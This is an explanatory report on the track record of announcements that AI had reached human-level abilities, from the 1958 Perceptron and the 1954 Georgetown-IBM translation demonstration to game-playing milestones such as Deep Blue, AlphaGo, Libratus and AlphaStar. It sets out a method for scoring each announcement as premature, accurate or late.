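# The track record of announcements that AI had crossed a capability threshold

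## What it means to announce that AI has crossed a threshold

Since the 1950s, researchers, companies, governments and newspapers have announced that machines had reached a level of ability previously found only in people. One of the best-known early cases is the Perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed this learning machine as a simplified model of the brain and presented it to the national press at the United States Weather Bureau on July 7, 1958. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, sponsored the event.

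The reporters watched a modest demonstration. Nobody had yet built a Perceptron, so the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a general-purpose computer, most likely ran a simulation of one. In its reconstruction of the day, *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) describes a stack of punch cards, each with a square on its left or right side. The program read the cards one at a time and adjusted its internal values as it went. After 30 or 40 cards it had learned to tell the two kinds apart, and in 100 trials it gave the right answer 97 times. The task was easier than it sounds, because the program grouped images by how much they overlapped in its field of view, not by shape. It could not have told triangles from squares of similar size if they were scattered over both sides.

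In July 1958, the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* reported that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a non-biological system able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to the next paragraph, the pilot machine was still about a year from completion. The New York Times described an embryo computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran a headline about a Frankenstein monster.

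Three years later, in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) put part of the blame for the project's poor standing among scientists on the press, for showing the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Dobson and Mosteirin are inclined to agree, at least about the Christian Science Monitor, whose reporter wrote that the system needed no human training. The newspapers were credulous, but the overstatement started with the people who built and paid for the system. The reporter's claim appears almost word for word in the Navy's newsletter, and it is also in the first paragraph of an article by Rosenblatt (1958) in the laboratory's own magazine that summer. Several pages later, Rosenblatt conceded that the version tested so far could not form meaningful classes by itself and drifted into giving the same answer to everything. The claim about learning without training rested on a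 theorem about a modified design that was still being simulated. Rosenblatt also warned readers not to expect practical applications soon.

The narrow reading of an announcement is what the test showed, and the broad reading is what the headline led people to believe. In 1958, the test showed that a program could learn to sort cards by the side a square was on. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* that the public understood that a brain could now be built, and that it would be capable of "everything that humans can do". The machine in fact imitated a single neuron, so this broad reading was nowhere near true, although the narrow one was. The Navy's own sentence falls somewhere between the two readings, and it was false of the system that reporters saw.

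### Announcements and their neighbours

In this report, an announcement is a public statement that an AI system has already reached a stated level of ability. This definition excludes forecasts, such as the most quoted sentence about the Perceptron, which said the Navy expected later machines to walk, talk and be conscious. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also made a forecast when he claimed that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist by the mid to late 1970s, as The Conversation recounts in an article on the field's booms and busts.

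Forecasts are easy to confuse with claims about what has already been shown, because news stories often put both in one paragraph and because forecasts sometimes come true. Software now recognises faces and translates speech, as the Times said later Perceptrons would, and Dobson and Mosteirin trace today's large neural networks directly to Rosenblatt's design. These developments support the forecast, but not the newsletter's statement about what Rosenblatt had proven by July 1958.

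Launching a product is different from claiming that it has reached a level of ability. When OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, the release itself showed only that people could now use it. Launch material often does include a claim about ability, such as that the product reasons like a graduate student. That claim is an announcement and is judged separately from the product.

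A score becomes an announcement only when someone claims that it shows a new capability. Rosenblatt made such a claim about the measurement "97 out of 100" when he told the Times that the device had learned right from left almost the way a child learns. Most leaderboard scores never come with a claim like this.

The announcements on record since the 1950s fall into roughly six kinds, which differ mainly in what it would take to settle them.

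| Kind | What the announcer says | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A contest won | The machine beat a champion, as IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 | The rules and the result |
| A human baseline passed | The machine scored higher than people on the same test | Both scores, and who the people were |
| An expert task done | The machine diagnoses, drafts or translates as well as a professional | A blind comparison on real work |
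| An open problem solved | The machine found an answer that nobody had | A check of the answer and a search of earlier work |
| General intelligence declared | The machine matches people more or less across the board | Unclear, since no test commands agreement |
| A risk threshold declared by a developer | The model may now be dangerous enough to need new safeguards | A threshold that the developer wrote, and largely its own tests |

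The claims in the last two rows are harder to check. Outsiders can judge a chess match or a mathematical proof against something the announcer did not write, since the rules of chess and the statement of the conjecture already existed. By contrast, a 2023 Microsoft paper, cited by The Conversation, described the performance of OpenAI's model GPT-4 as "strikingly close to human-level performance", and it is hard to tell from those words what result would have counted against them. Declarations of risk are also unusual because the developer is reporting bad news about its own product, and often says only that it cannot rule the danger out.

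### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Many of these announcements rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. In the Allen AI Science test, for example, a system reads a short paragraph posing a middle-school science problem and picks an answer from several choices.

A machine's score means little without a human score to compare it with, known as the human baseline. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) asks whether machines could pass the Allen test at the level of a competent middle schooler. A class that had not studied the material would set a lower baseline and a class of science teachers a higher one, so the same machine could be above or below "human level" depending on who took the test. The Perceptron's score of 97 looks impressive compared with the 50 or so expected from guessing, but less so compared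 with a human score, since any of the reporters in the room could presumably have sorted all hundred cards correctly.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the ceiling that the test no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation systematically. Suppose two models get 97 and 98 questions right on a 100-question test. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of a score at that level is about 1.7 points (the square root of 0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 100), so the one-point lead could easily be luck. An announcement of "the best score ever" on a saturated test may therefore be no news, though "nearly every question right" can still be true and worth knowing.

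### Who announces, and what they stand to gain

Laboratories have the most obvious motive for making such announcements. In Dobson and Mosteirin's account, Rosenblatt was the Perceptron's chief publicist and fundraiser as well as its inventor. The Office of Naval Research spent $40,000 on the project in 1958 and, according to press reports at the time, planned to spend $100,000 in 1959. The Navy also wanted the project to succeed, partly because it hoped for machines that could interpret reconnaissance photographs. The Christian Science Monitor presented the Perceptron as a possible answer to Soviet technology. But Rosenblatt told The New Yorker in December 1958 that Marshall Yovits, the project's sponsor at the naval office, disapproved of the loose talk about mechanical brains and preferred the term "self-organizing system".

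By the early 1970s many people regarded the Perceptron as an oversold failure, and Dobson and Mosteirin think that the 1958 coverage contributed to this. How much of the damage came from overselling is open to dispute, though, because researchers who favoured programs built from explicit symbols and rules were competing for the same military funding and had an interest in seeing the Perceptron fail. Complaints about hype tend to overlook that people who deny that a machine has crossed a threshold can have incentives too.

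*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how the whole field has gone several times from optimistic predictions and heavy investment to disappointment and reduced funding. If that is right, laboratories have an incentive to overstate their results, because the one that makes the announcement gets the attention and the grant, while the later loss of confidence affects everyone in the field, including those who had been careful.

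The other parties' motives are easier to infer than to document. A newspaper can fill a front page with "machine thinks" but gains very little from printing the correction. Contest organisers want somebody to win eventually, because a prize that no one comes near stops attracting notice, but a win under slack rules can permanently discredit the contest. Investors may not mind which reading is true so long as the product sells. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* similarly observes that behind headlines such as "AI has arrived" were applications that fell short of the field's ambitions but were good enough to make money from. An investor who has paid a price that assumes the broad reading, however, has reason to keep others believing it. Regulators mostly receive announcements rather than make them. They lose credibility if they act on a false one, but if they wait until nobody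 doubts an announcement, they may act only after the harm has occurred.

### The AI effect

The pressures described so far encourage announcing too much too soon, but what researchers call the AI effect works in the opposite direction. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. The ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is the converse tendency to readily imagine intelligence in a computer's behaviour. Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing machines by conversation, expected both. He remarked that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. He also wanted judges who were not experts on machines, presumably because experts would explain the achievement away.

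The historian Pamela McCorduck made the classic complaint that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The same thing happened with chess. Before 1997, many people took master-level play as a sign of intelligence, but after Deep Blue's win, critics objected that it had relied on brute-force search.

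*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which quotes McCorduck, argues that the critics had a point. A person can become good at chess only by having a general capacity to acquire skills, so skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence in a person. A chess program, however, gets its skill from its programmers, so the intelligence on display is mostly theirs. On this view, skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is something like learning new tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) draws a similar practical distinction, recommending tests of the task for specialised systems and tests of an underlying ability for systems meant to be general.

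Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and that remains true whatever anyone later decides about the nature of thinking. The match did not establish that Deep Blue thinks, which is a claim about an ability rather than a task. Critics seem right to doubt that claim, but they overreach when they use the doubt to mark down the announcement of the win. Now that phones play strong chess, someone looking back may feel that IBM announced little, and may score the announcement as premature (made before the machine met the test) even though it was exactly right on its own terms. Hype leads people to overstate what a result meant, while the AI effect leads them to understate it, sometimes decades later and without anyone noticing that the standard has changed.

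A list of announcements will probably miss some thresholds that machines crossed with little notice, because few people record when machines acquired an ability once it has stopped seeming interesting. Reading printed text, for example, was once a core problem of AI and is now a standard feature of office equipment.

The standard for success can also become easier over time. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* points out that early researchers measured translation systems by their distance from complete accuracy, because a wrong translation could set off a political crisis. The systems of 2017 did impressively well on typical sentences but could fail badly on novel text. They were valuable, but they had succeeded at an easier task than the original one. Judging whether a system has crossed a threshold therefore requires knowing how people understood the test before the system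 succeeded. In many of the older cases, including the Perceptron, nobody had written a test down.

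## How to score an announcement as premature, accurate or late

If nobody wrote down a test before the machine succeeded, the person scoring the announcement has to write one afterwards, usually knowing how things turned out. The following procedure is meant to keep that knowledge from influencing the score.

1. Quote the claim in its original words.
2. Write out its narrow reading and its broad reading.
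3. State a criterion for each reading, meaning a written test of whether a machine had reached the announced level. Use only what people knew at the time.
4. Find the crossing date, the earliest date on which good evidence shows that a machine met the criterion.
5. Subtract the crossing date from the announcement date to get the lag.
6. Assign a verdict.
7. Write down what evidence would change it.

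The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of January 1954 introduced most of the public to the idea that computers might translate languages. It is a good example because its two readings lead to very different scores.

### Quoting the claim

The demonstration took place on January 7, 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Latin letters, onto cards. An IBM 701 computer read the cards and printed English a few seconds later. Léon Dostert, head of the language institute at Georgetown University, planned the experiment with the linguist Paul Garvin, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), opened: "Russian was translated into English by an electronic 'brain' today for the first time." It said the machine had translated more than sixty sentences smoothly and called the result "an unqualified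 success".

A scorer should copy the claim's wording from the original document, because claims change as people retell them. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the sources of many early AI predictions, concluded that later writers often exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. For instance, the forecast that The Conversation attributes to Marvin Minsky seems to come from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains at least one basic error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

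Copying the claim also separates it from any forecast printed beside it. In the press release, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. Within days, *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954) reported a broader forecast in the Christian Science Monitor, that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating all languages within a few years. Both statements are forecasts, so neither gets a verdict. Dostert's five-year deadline, January 1959, is still worth noting because it shows what the announcers thought they had not yet done.

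### Writing the two readings

An announcement gets two verdicts because a single verdict would depend mostly on which reading the scorer chose. Claims made after the 1950s can also be read in more than one way. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers may expect a "state of the art" model to win by a meaningful margin, to win on most tasks, and to keep its lead if a few tasks are dropped from the benchmark. First place in a ranking guarantees only the best average score. On ten public benchmarks, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these three expectations.

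A scorer writing the narrow reading for 1954 needs to know what the program did. Its dictionary held 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately, with at most two English equivalents for each. Number codes on the entries determined which of six rules the program applied. For example, *ugl-* is the stem of the Russian words for "angle" and "coal". Its code made the program check the ending that followed. The code for *-a* selected "angle", and the code for *-ya* selected "coal". Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so *gyeneral mayor* became "major general".

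Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "They produce starch out of potatoes". About twenty covered other subjects ("Vladimir appears for work late in the morning"), and reporters mostly quoted these. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), the sample had no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and the rules could not search beyond adjacent items. Read narrowly, the announcement was that a computer had turned a prepared set of simple Russian sentences into readable English by looking up words, choosing between equivalents and rearranging them.

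Evidence for the broad reading has to come from people writing at the time, because otherwise the scorer can invent a public misunderstanding to suit the story. *Electronic Brain Translates Russian*, published in Chemical and Engineering News in 1954, said in the present tense that "Russian scientific works are being translated to English." The following year, Jacob Ornstein complained in Science that the enthusiastic coverage had left people thinking the main difficulties were over. Hutchins quotes the passage in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

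A verdict against the broad reading does not mean that Dostert lied. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and the newspapers mentioned the 250 words. But *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) followed that figure with the remark that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store, which made the limit sound like a shortage of storage when the harder problem was the grammar.

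### Fixing the criteria

The scorer has to write the criteria before looking at later events, because almost any criterion is defensible once the outcome is known. A scorer who knows that good machine translation took decades may ask more of the 1954 system than people did at the time, and one who is used to a translation app may ask less. Even after reading the critics of early AI, Muehlhauser was unsure whether they would have persuaded him at the time, or whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions. Nobody can unlearn the outcome, so the practical safeguard is to take the criterion's wording from documents of the period.

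The test for the broad reading comes mostly from Dostert's remark about the Russian book. A machine passes if it translates a Russian scientific text that its builders have not prepared for into English that a scientist can use, without anyone reworking the output. The narrow test requires only that the machine print correct English for the prepared sentences, using its dictionary and rules, with no human help between the card and the printout.

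A claim is "unresolvable" if there is no fair criterion for testing it. For example, IBM's 1954 press release credited the 701 computer with creating inside itself a working model of another "brain". Nobody at the time said what would count as such a model, and any test written now would be the scorer's own invention. If the criterion is clear but the evidence is thin, the scorer should instead give a range of crossing dates and say how confident they are in the verdict.

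### Finding the crossing date and the lag

The lag is the announcement date minus the crossing date. An announcement is premature if the lag is negative, accurate if it is zero to three months, and late if it is longer. If no machine has met the criterion yet, there is no crossing date, and the announcement is premature by an amount that is still growing.

The three-month allowance for late announcements is a convention. It gives developers time to repeat a result, write it up and arrange an event. Without it, careful announcers would count as late. A one-year window would be too generous now that several newer models can appear in that time. An announcement made even a week early gets no allowance because, unlike a late one, it was false when people read it. Any cut-off will be harsh on a few borderline cases, so the lag should appear next to the verdict to let readers apply a different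 window.

Hutchins reconstructed the 701's English output from the published rules and dictionary entries. He concludes that the program translated the chemistry sentences by rule, rather than printing whole sentences from memory as rival research groups suspected, and that with a bigger dictionary it could have handled more sentences of the same patterns. The team had written entries and codes specifically to fit the other sentences. This is a modest achievement, but it meets the narrow reading's criterion, which concerns prepared sentences. IBM dated the first translation to the day of the demonstration, although Sheridan must have tested the program beforehand. Unless those tests succeeded before October 7, 1953, the verdict is "accurate".

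The evidence against the broad reading comes mainly from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the American sponsors of machine translation set up in 1964. ALPAC (1966) reported that there had so far been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that it expected none soon. When Georgetown's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct it, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than human translation. In one of the committee's samples, a system based on Georgetown's left the Russian word for "rats" untranslated and turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". In a 1965 reading test on physics documents, people given uncorrected machine output were 21 percent slower than those given human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

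Dostert's forecast had therefore also failed. Hutchins (1996) says in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

The date when a machine met the broad criterion depends on how good a usable translation has to be. Hutchins reports in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that research after 1966 turned to systems that needed human assistance with technical documents, which suggests that no machine met the criterion before the 1990s. By 2019, human judges in the field's main annual competition were rating some systems as equal to human translators on news in a few language pairs. A system that good would very likely give a scientist a usable text, though the judges were reading news, not science. The lag is therefore between about −40 and −65 years.

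If the threshold were a translation as good as a professional's, the crossing would come later still. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machines had passed the human reference translation in accuracy but not in fluency, while according to *REBEAL* (2026) human references are no longer the best translations. This dispute matters a great deal for claims of parity with translators, but the 1954 announcement scores as "premature" on any of these dates.

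| Reading | Crossing date | Lag | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | On or shortly before January 7, 1954 | Probably under three months | Accurate | A log of a full successful run before October 7, 1953 (late), or proof that the machine printed stored sentences whole (premature) |
| Broad | Between the 1990s and 2019 | About −40 to −65 years | Premature | Proof that a machine was already producing usable translations of unprepared Russian articles by January 1954 |

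Filling in the last column shows which verdicts depend on a single document. A logbook could overturn the narrow verdict, but almost no discovery would change the broad one.

### Scoring a precautionary declaration

A precautionary declaration is scored slightly differently. In this kind of announcement, a developer says that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a risk threshold, and that it will act as if the model had. This is a claim about the developer's evidence, so the narrow criterion is whether the evidence available on the day of the declaration left the question open. If it did, the declaration is accurate, even if a better test later clears the model. If the evidence had already ruled out a crossing, the declaration is premature. If the developer had been unable to rule out a crossing for more than three months, the declaration is late.

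The broad reading, that the model has the dangerous ability, gets a separate verdict under the ordinary rules. That verdict will often be "unresolvable", because developers do not always say what result would show whether the model has the ability.

If a developer announces that it cannot rule out a capability and later tests clear the model, the announcement should still be scored as accurate, because scoring it as false would penalise caution. A doctor who isolates a patient while waiting for a test result has not made a mistake if the result is negative. However, a developer that tests badly can rule out very little, so its announcement can be "accurate" even if it has learned little about the model. The scorer should therefore also record how much effort the developer put into testing.

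### How scoring goes wrong

Even a scorer who starts with a written criterion can let it drift. ALPAC counted any need for human editing as failure, but Dostert had written in 1955 that the output might need some stylistic revision, as human translations do. Adopting ALPAC's definition would make the test harder than the announcers intended. Requiring only the gist would make it easier, and a scorer who did so could date the crossing to the mid-1960s, since ALPAC conceded that raw machine output was "decipherable for the most part". The broad claim would then look about one decade early instead of four or more.

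Another mistake is to judge one reading of an announcement by evidence for the other. ALPAC printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system and invited readers to notice how much better they were than recent output. Hutchins regards this as perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method, because the early program was built only for a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones worked on unprepared text. The committee had drawn the right distinction in a footnote, granting that several experiments had produced excellent output from "simple or selected text".

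Today's translation systems can help date the crossing, because the criterion is what any machine could do, but they cannot show that a 1954 program with 250 dictionary entries had established anything about Russian books. Dostert said that those in charge of the demonstration considered it "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible, and machines do now translate. But Hutchins reports that the Georgetown group abandoned the 1954 coding after studying it for a few months, and today's systems learn from large collections of text instead of following handwritten codes.

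A scorer should date the crossing from match records, test logs or the dates in a technical paper, and use the date of the headlines only when none of these survives. If the scorer uses the headline date, every lag is zero and no announcement can be late. Laboratories often know about a result well before the public does. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015, but the company didn't reveal this until January 2016.

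## How to judge a claimed victory at a game

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional slightly late. The program finished beating Fan Hui, the European champion, on October 9, 2015, and DeepMind's paper appeared in Nature three months and 18 days later, on January 27. On a narrow reading, DeepMind claimed that a program had beaten a professional at Go on a full-sized board without a handicap, which had been true since October.

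The broad interpretation, that computers could now beat the best players in the world, was premature. Professional ranks in Go run from 1 dan to 9 dan, and Fan was 2 dan. Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player from South Korea, judged from the games that AlphaGo played at the level of a top amateur, and thought he could give it a head start of a stone or two. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had spent years on checkers programs, said the real achievement would come when a program faced someone "in the true top echelon". AlphaGo beat Lee within seven weeks of the announcement.

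Five questions help in judging a claim of this kind, and they are listed here roughly in order of the effort needed to answer them. The first three are how strong the opponent was, how many games they played and how much luck was involved, and a match report usually has the answers. The fourth is whether the rules or the interface favoured the machine. The fifth is whether the result survives an opponent who looks for weaknesses, which can take a research team a year to find out.

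### The opponent

In 1962 a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey wrote that no human had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954. Many people took the game to mean that computers had mastered checkers. The following year Nealey won a six-game rematch, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world title, and lost all eight.

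Marion Tinsley was the opponent who mattered in checkers. He had lost only a handful of games since 1950. Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook finished second to him in the 1990 US championship and lost a 1992 match to him by four wins to two, with 33 draws. When they met again in August 1994, the first six games were drawn. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the man-machine world title by forfeit.

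Chinook was now champion, but nobody had learned whether it was better than Marion Tinsley, the previous champion. It defended the title in January 1995 against Don Lafferty, another leading player, with one win and 31 draws. Strong checkers players draw nearly every game, so even a long match produces very few decisive results. Schaeffer's group eventually avoided this problem by analyzing the game itself. In July 2007 they announced a proof that perfect play from the standard starting position leads to a draw, based on a computation that began in 1989 and finished at the end of April 2007. A program that follows the proof cannot lose from that position against any opponent.

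### The number of games

Suppose two players are equally strong and the game has no draws. Each game is then a fair coin toss, and a five-game match can go 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. A given player wins all five games in one of those ways and exactly four in another five. That player therefore has a 6/32, or 19 percent, chance of winning 4–1 or better without being any stronger than the opponent.

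AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. If it would really have won 80 percent of its games against him, a score that good or better would have come up 74 percent of the time. The result therefore favours that hypothesis over equality by about four to one, which is useful evidence but a long way from settling the matter. By this measure the match against the weaker opponent was more decisive: an equal player would beat Fan 5–0 only 3 percent of the time. (AlphaGo also played Fan five informal games at a faster pace and lost two of them. An 8–2 score over all ten has a chance of about 5 percent.)

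Better evidence came around the start of 2017, when an improved AlphaGo, playing online as Master, won 60 fast games against leading professionals and lost none. A player equal to its opponents would win 60 games in a row less than once in a billion billion attempts. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* begins its entry on superhuman play with that month. On its own, the Ke Jie match is weaker evidence than the online games, though it is more famous, because an equal player would win three in a row one time in eight.

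January 2017 is the earliest date when public games show that a machine was stronger than any human at Go. DeepMind had improved the program since it played Lee, so the later games cannot establish how good the March 2016 version was, though it may well have been the best player in the world already. A scorer who gives more weight to the Fan Hui games and the 4–1 win over Lee could reasonably call the broad claim of March 2016 accurate.

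Small differences in strength take far more games to detect than large ones. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for a card-battle video game. After 1,000 games, the win rate still had a margin of error of three percentage points either way. The testers fixed the number of games in advance, which kept them from stopping while their program happened to be ahead.

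### Luck

Luck affects results in backgammon and poker, so a win at either is weaker evidence of skill than the same score at Go. In July 1979 the backgammon program BKG 9.8, written by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, beat the world champion Luigi Villa 7–1 in Monte Carlo. The score counts points, and players can double the number at stake during a game, so even a lopsided result may depend on a few rolls.

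Berliner reviewed the match and concluded that the dice had favoured his program, BKG. Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time, while BKG had missed the best move in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice. Counting errors move by move is a good method because it removes most of the luck, but few people who announce a victory have applied it to their own result. In the 1990s, programs reached the level that Berliner's had appeared to reach. IBM's TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself, came within a point of a leading professional over 40 games in 1993.

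In the spring of 2015, Carnegie Mellon's poker program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The humans finished $732,713 ahead in chips, about 9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. The university called this a statistical tie because the lead was not significant at the 95 percent level, though it was significant at the 90 percent level.

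The phrase was statistically correct but misleading about Claudico's strength, because a test that fails to find a difference hasn't shown that there is none. Those two significance levels imply that Claudico's results were compatible with anything from rough equality to a human advantage of 18 to 20 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a very large margin among professionals.

In January 2017 the same group's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four specialists in this form of poker. It beat all four, winning a total of $1,766,250, or nearly 15 big blinds per 100 hands. If the two sides had been equally good, the chance of such a lead would have been about 1 in 5,000. The result was good evidence that AI had mastered two-player poker, but it didn't show that AI had mastered the game as people usually play it, with more than two players. A successor called Pluribus beat professionals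 at six-player tables in 2019.

### The rules and the interface

In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of its match with Garry Kasparov, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world chess champion at a regular time limit. Kasparov won the match 4–2. In May 1997 an updated Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. A player only as strong as Kasparov would have an even chance of winning at least two of the three games that weren't drawn.

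The match conditions favored Deep Blue. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while he saw none of Deep Blue's recent ones, and the rules let the programmers modify the machine between games. Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened in the second game. IBM denied it and refused to give him the machine's logs, though it published them later. It also turned down a rematch and dismantled the computer. Deep Blue won the match, but a single narrow win under those conditions is poor evidence of who would have won a rematch.

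Humans got better terms in later matches. Before facing Deep Fritz in 2002, Vladimir Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of the program, and its developers froze the code. He drew 4–4, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, with five wins and a draw. An equal player would win all five decisive games one time in 32. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. In December 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then world champion, 4–2, although he had again practised with the program and could see its opening library during play. He also overlooked a mate in one, so this match too was closer than it looks. Computers probably became stronger than the best humans in 2005 or 2006, eight or nine years after Deep Blue's win.

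With video games, the interface can matter more than the match rules. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 the month before at StarCraft II, in which players command armies in real time. Komincz had to move a camera around the map and click with a mouse, while AlphaStar took in the whole visible map at once and clicked very precisely. DeepMind had capped its actions over each five-second window, but AlphaStar could still act in bursts too fast for any human to match. DeepMind then retrained it to use a camera, and this version lost a rematch with Komincz. One loss by a hastily trained program does not prove that the camera view had decided the earlier games, but the five wins could have come from speed and vision as easily as from strategy.

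The corrected test was much better. From July 2019, a version of AlphaStar with tighter limits played anonymously on the public European ladder, and by the end of August it had reached Grandmaster level, among the top 0.2 percent of players. DeepMind announced the result on October 30. David Silver, who led the work, called it "the top tier of human performance". David Churchill, who ran StarCraft tournaments for programs, thought AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to a world champion. Both men can be right, because the top 0.2 percent of a large ladder includes many people who would lose badly to the champion.

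The conditions of a match matter just as much when a human wins. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the leading freely available Go program, 2–1. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out the handicap. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, which gave him an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. He had five hours on his clock, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Specialists had still expected him to lose, so the result helps show how large the gap is, but it doesn't suggest that humans have caught up.

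The verdicts below rest on ordinary play, before anyone goes hunting for flaws.

| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program, 1962 | Won a game against Nealey: accurate | Plays checkers like a top master: premature by about 28 years |
| BKG 9.8, 1979 | Beat the world champion in a match: accurate | Plays better than the champion: premature by about 14 to 20 years |
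| Chinook, 1994 | Took the man-machine title: accurate | Stronger than any human: premature by between 5 months and 13 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Beat Kasparov in a match: accurate | Computers outplay the best humans: premature by 8 to 10 years |
| Checkers solved, 2007 | Perfect play from the start is a draw: accurate | Nobody can beat the program: accurate |
| Claudico's "tie", 2015 | No significant difference at the 95 percent level: accurate | As good as top professionals: premature by about 21 months |
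| AlphaGo and Fan Hui, January 2016 | Beat a professional on even terms: late, with a lag of 3 months and 18 days | Can beat the world's best: premature by 7 weeks |
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Won the match 4–1: accurate | Stronger than any human: premature by about 10 months, with low confidence |
| Libratus, January 2017 | Beat four specialists at two-player poker: accurate | AI has mastered poker: premature by about 2½ years |
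| AlphaGo and Ke Jie, May 2017 | Won the match 3–0: accurate | Stronger than any human: late, with a lag of nearly 5 months |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Beat a professional 5–0 the month before: accurate | Matches professionals on human terms: premature by about 7 months |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Reached Grandmaster under tighter limits: accurate | Stronger than the best players: premature, and DeepMind's tests set no crossing date |

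### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A champion's record comes from opponents who are trying to play well, but an opponent can also deliberately play badly in a way that a particular program cannot handle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to do this to the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and working up to the strongest. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies.

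The first adversary won on a technicality by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained again.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 36 games out of 50.

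This adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Head-to-head results therefore cannot reveal this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* found the same thing in its card game, where programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) sets his 2022 win beside Lee Sedol's remark that Go programs are an "entity that cannot be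 defeated". Similar programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness.

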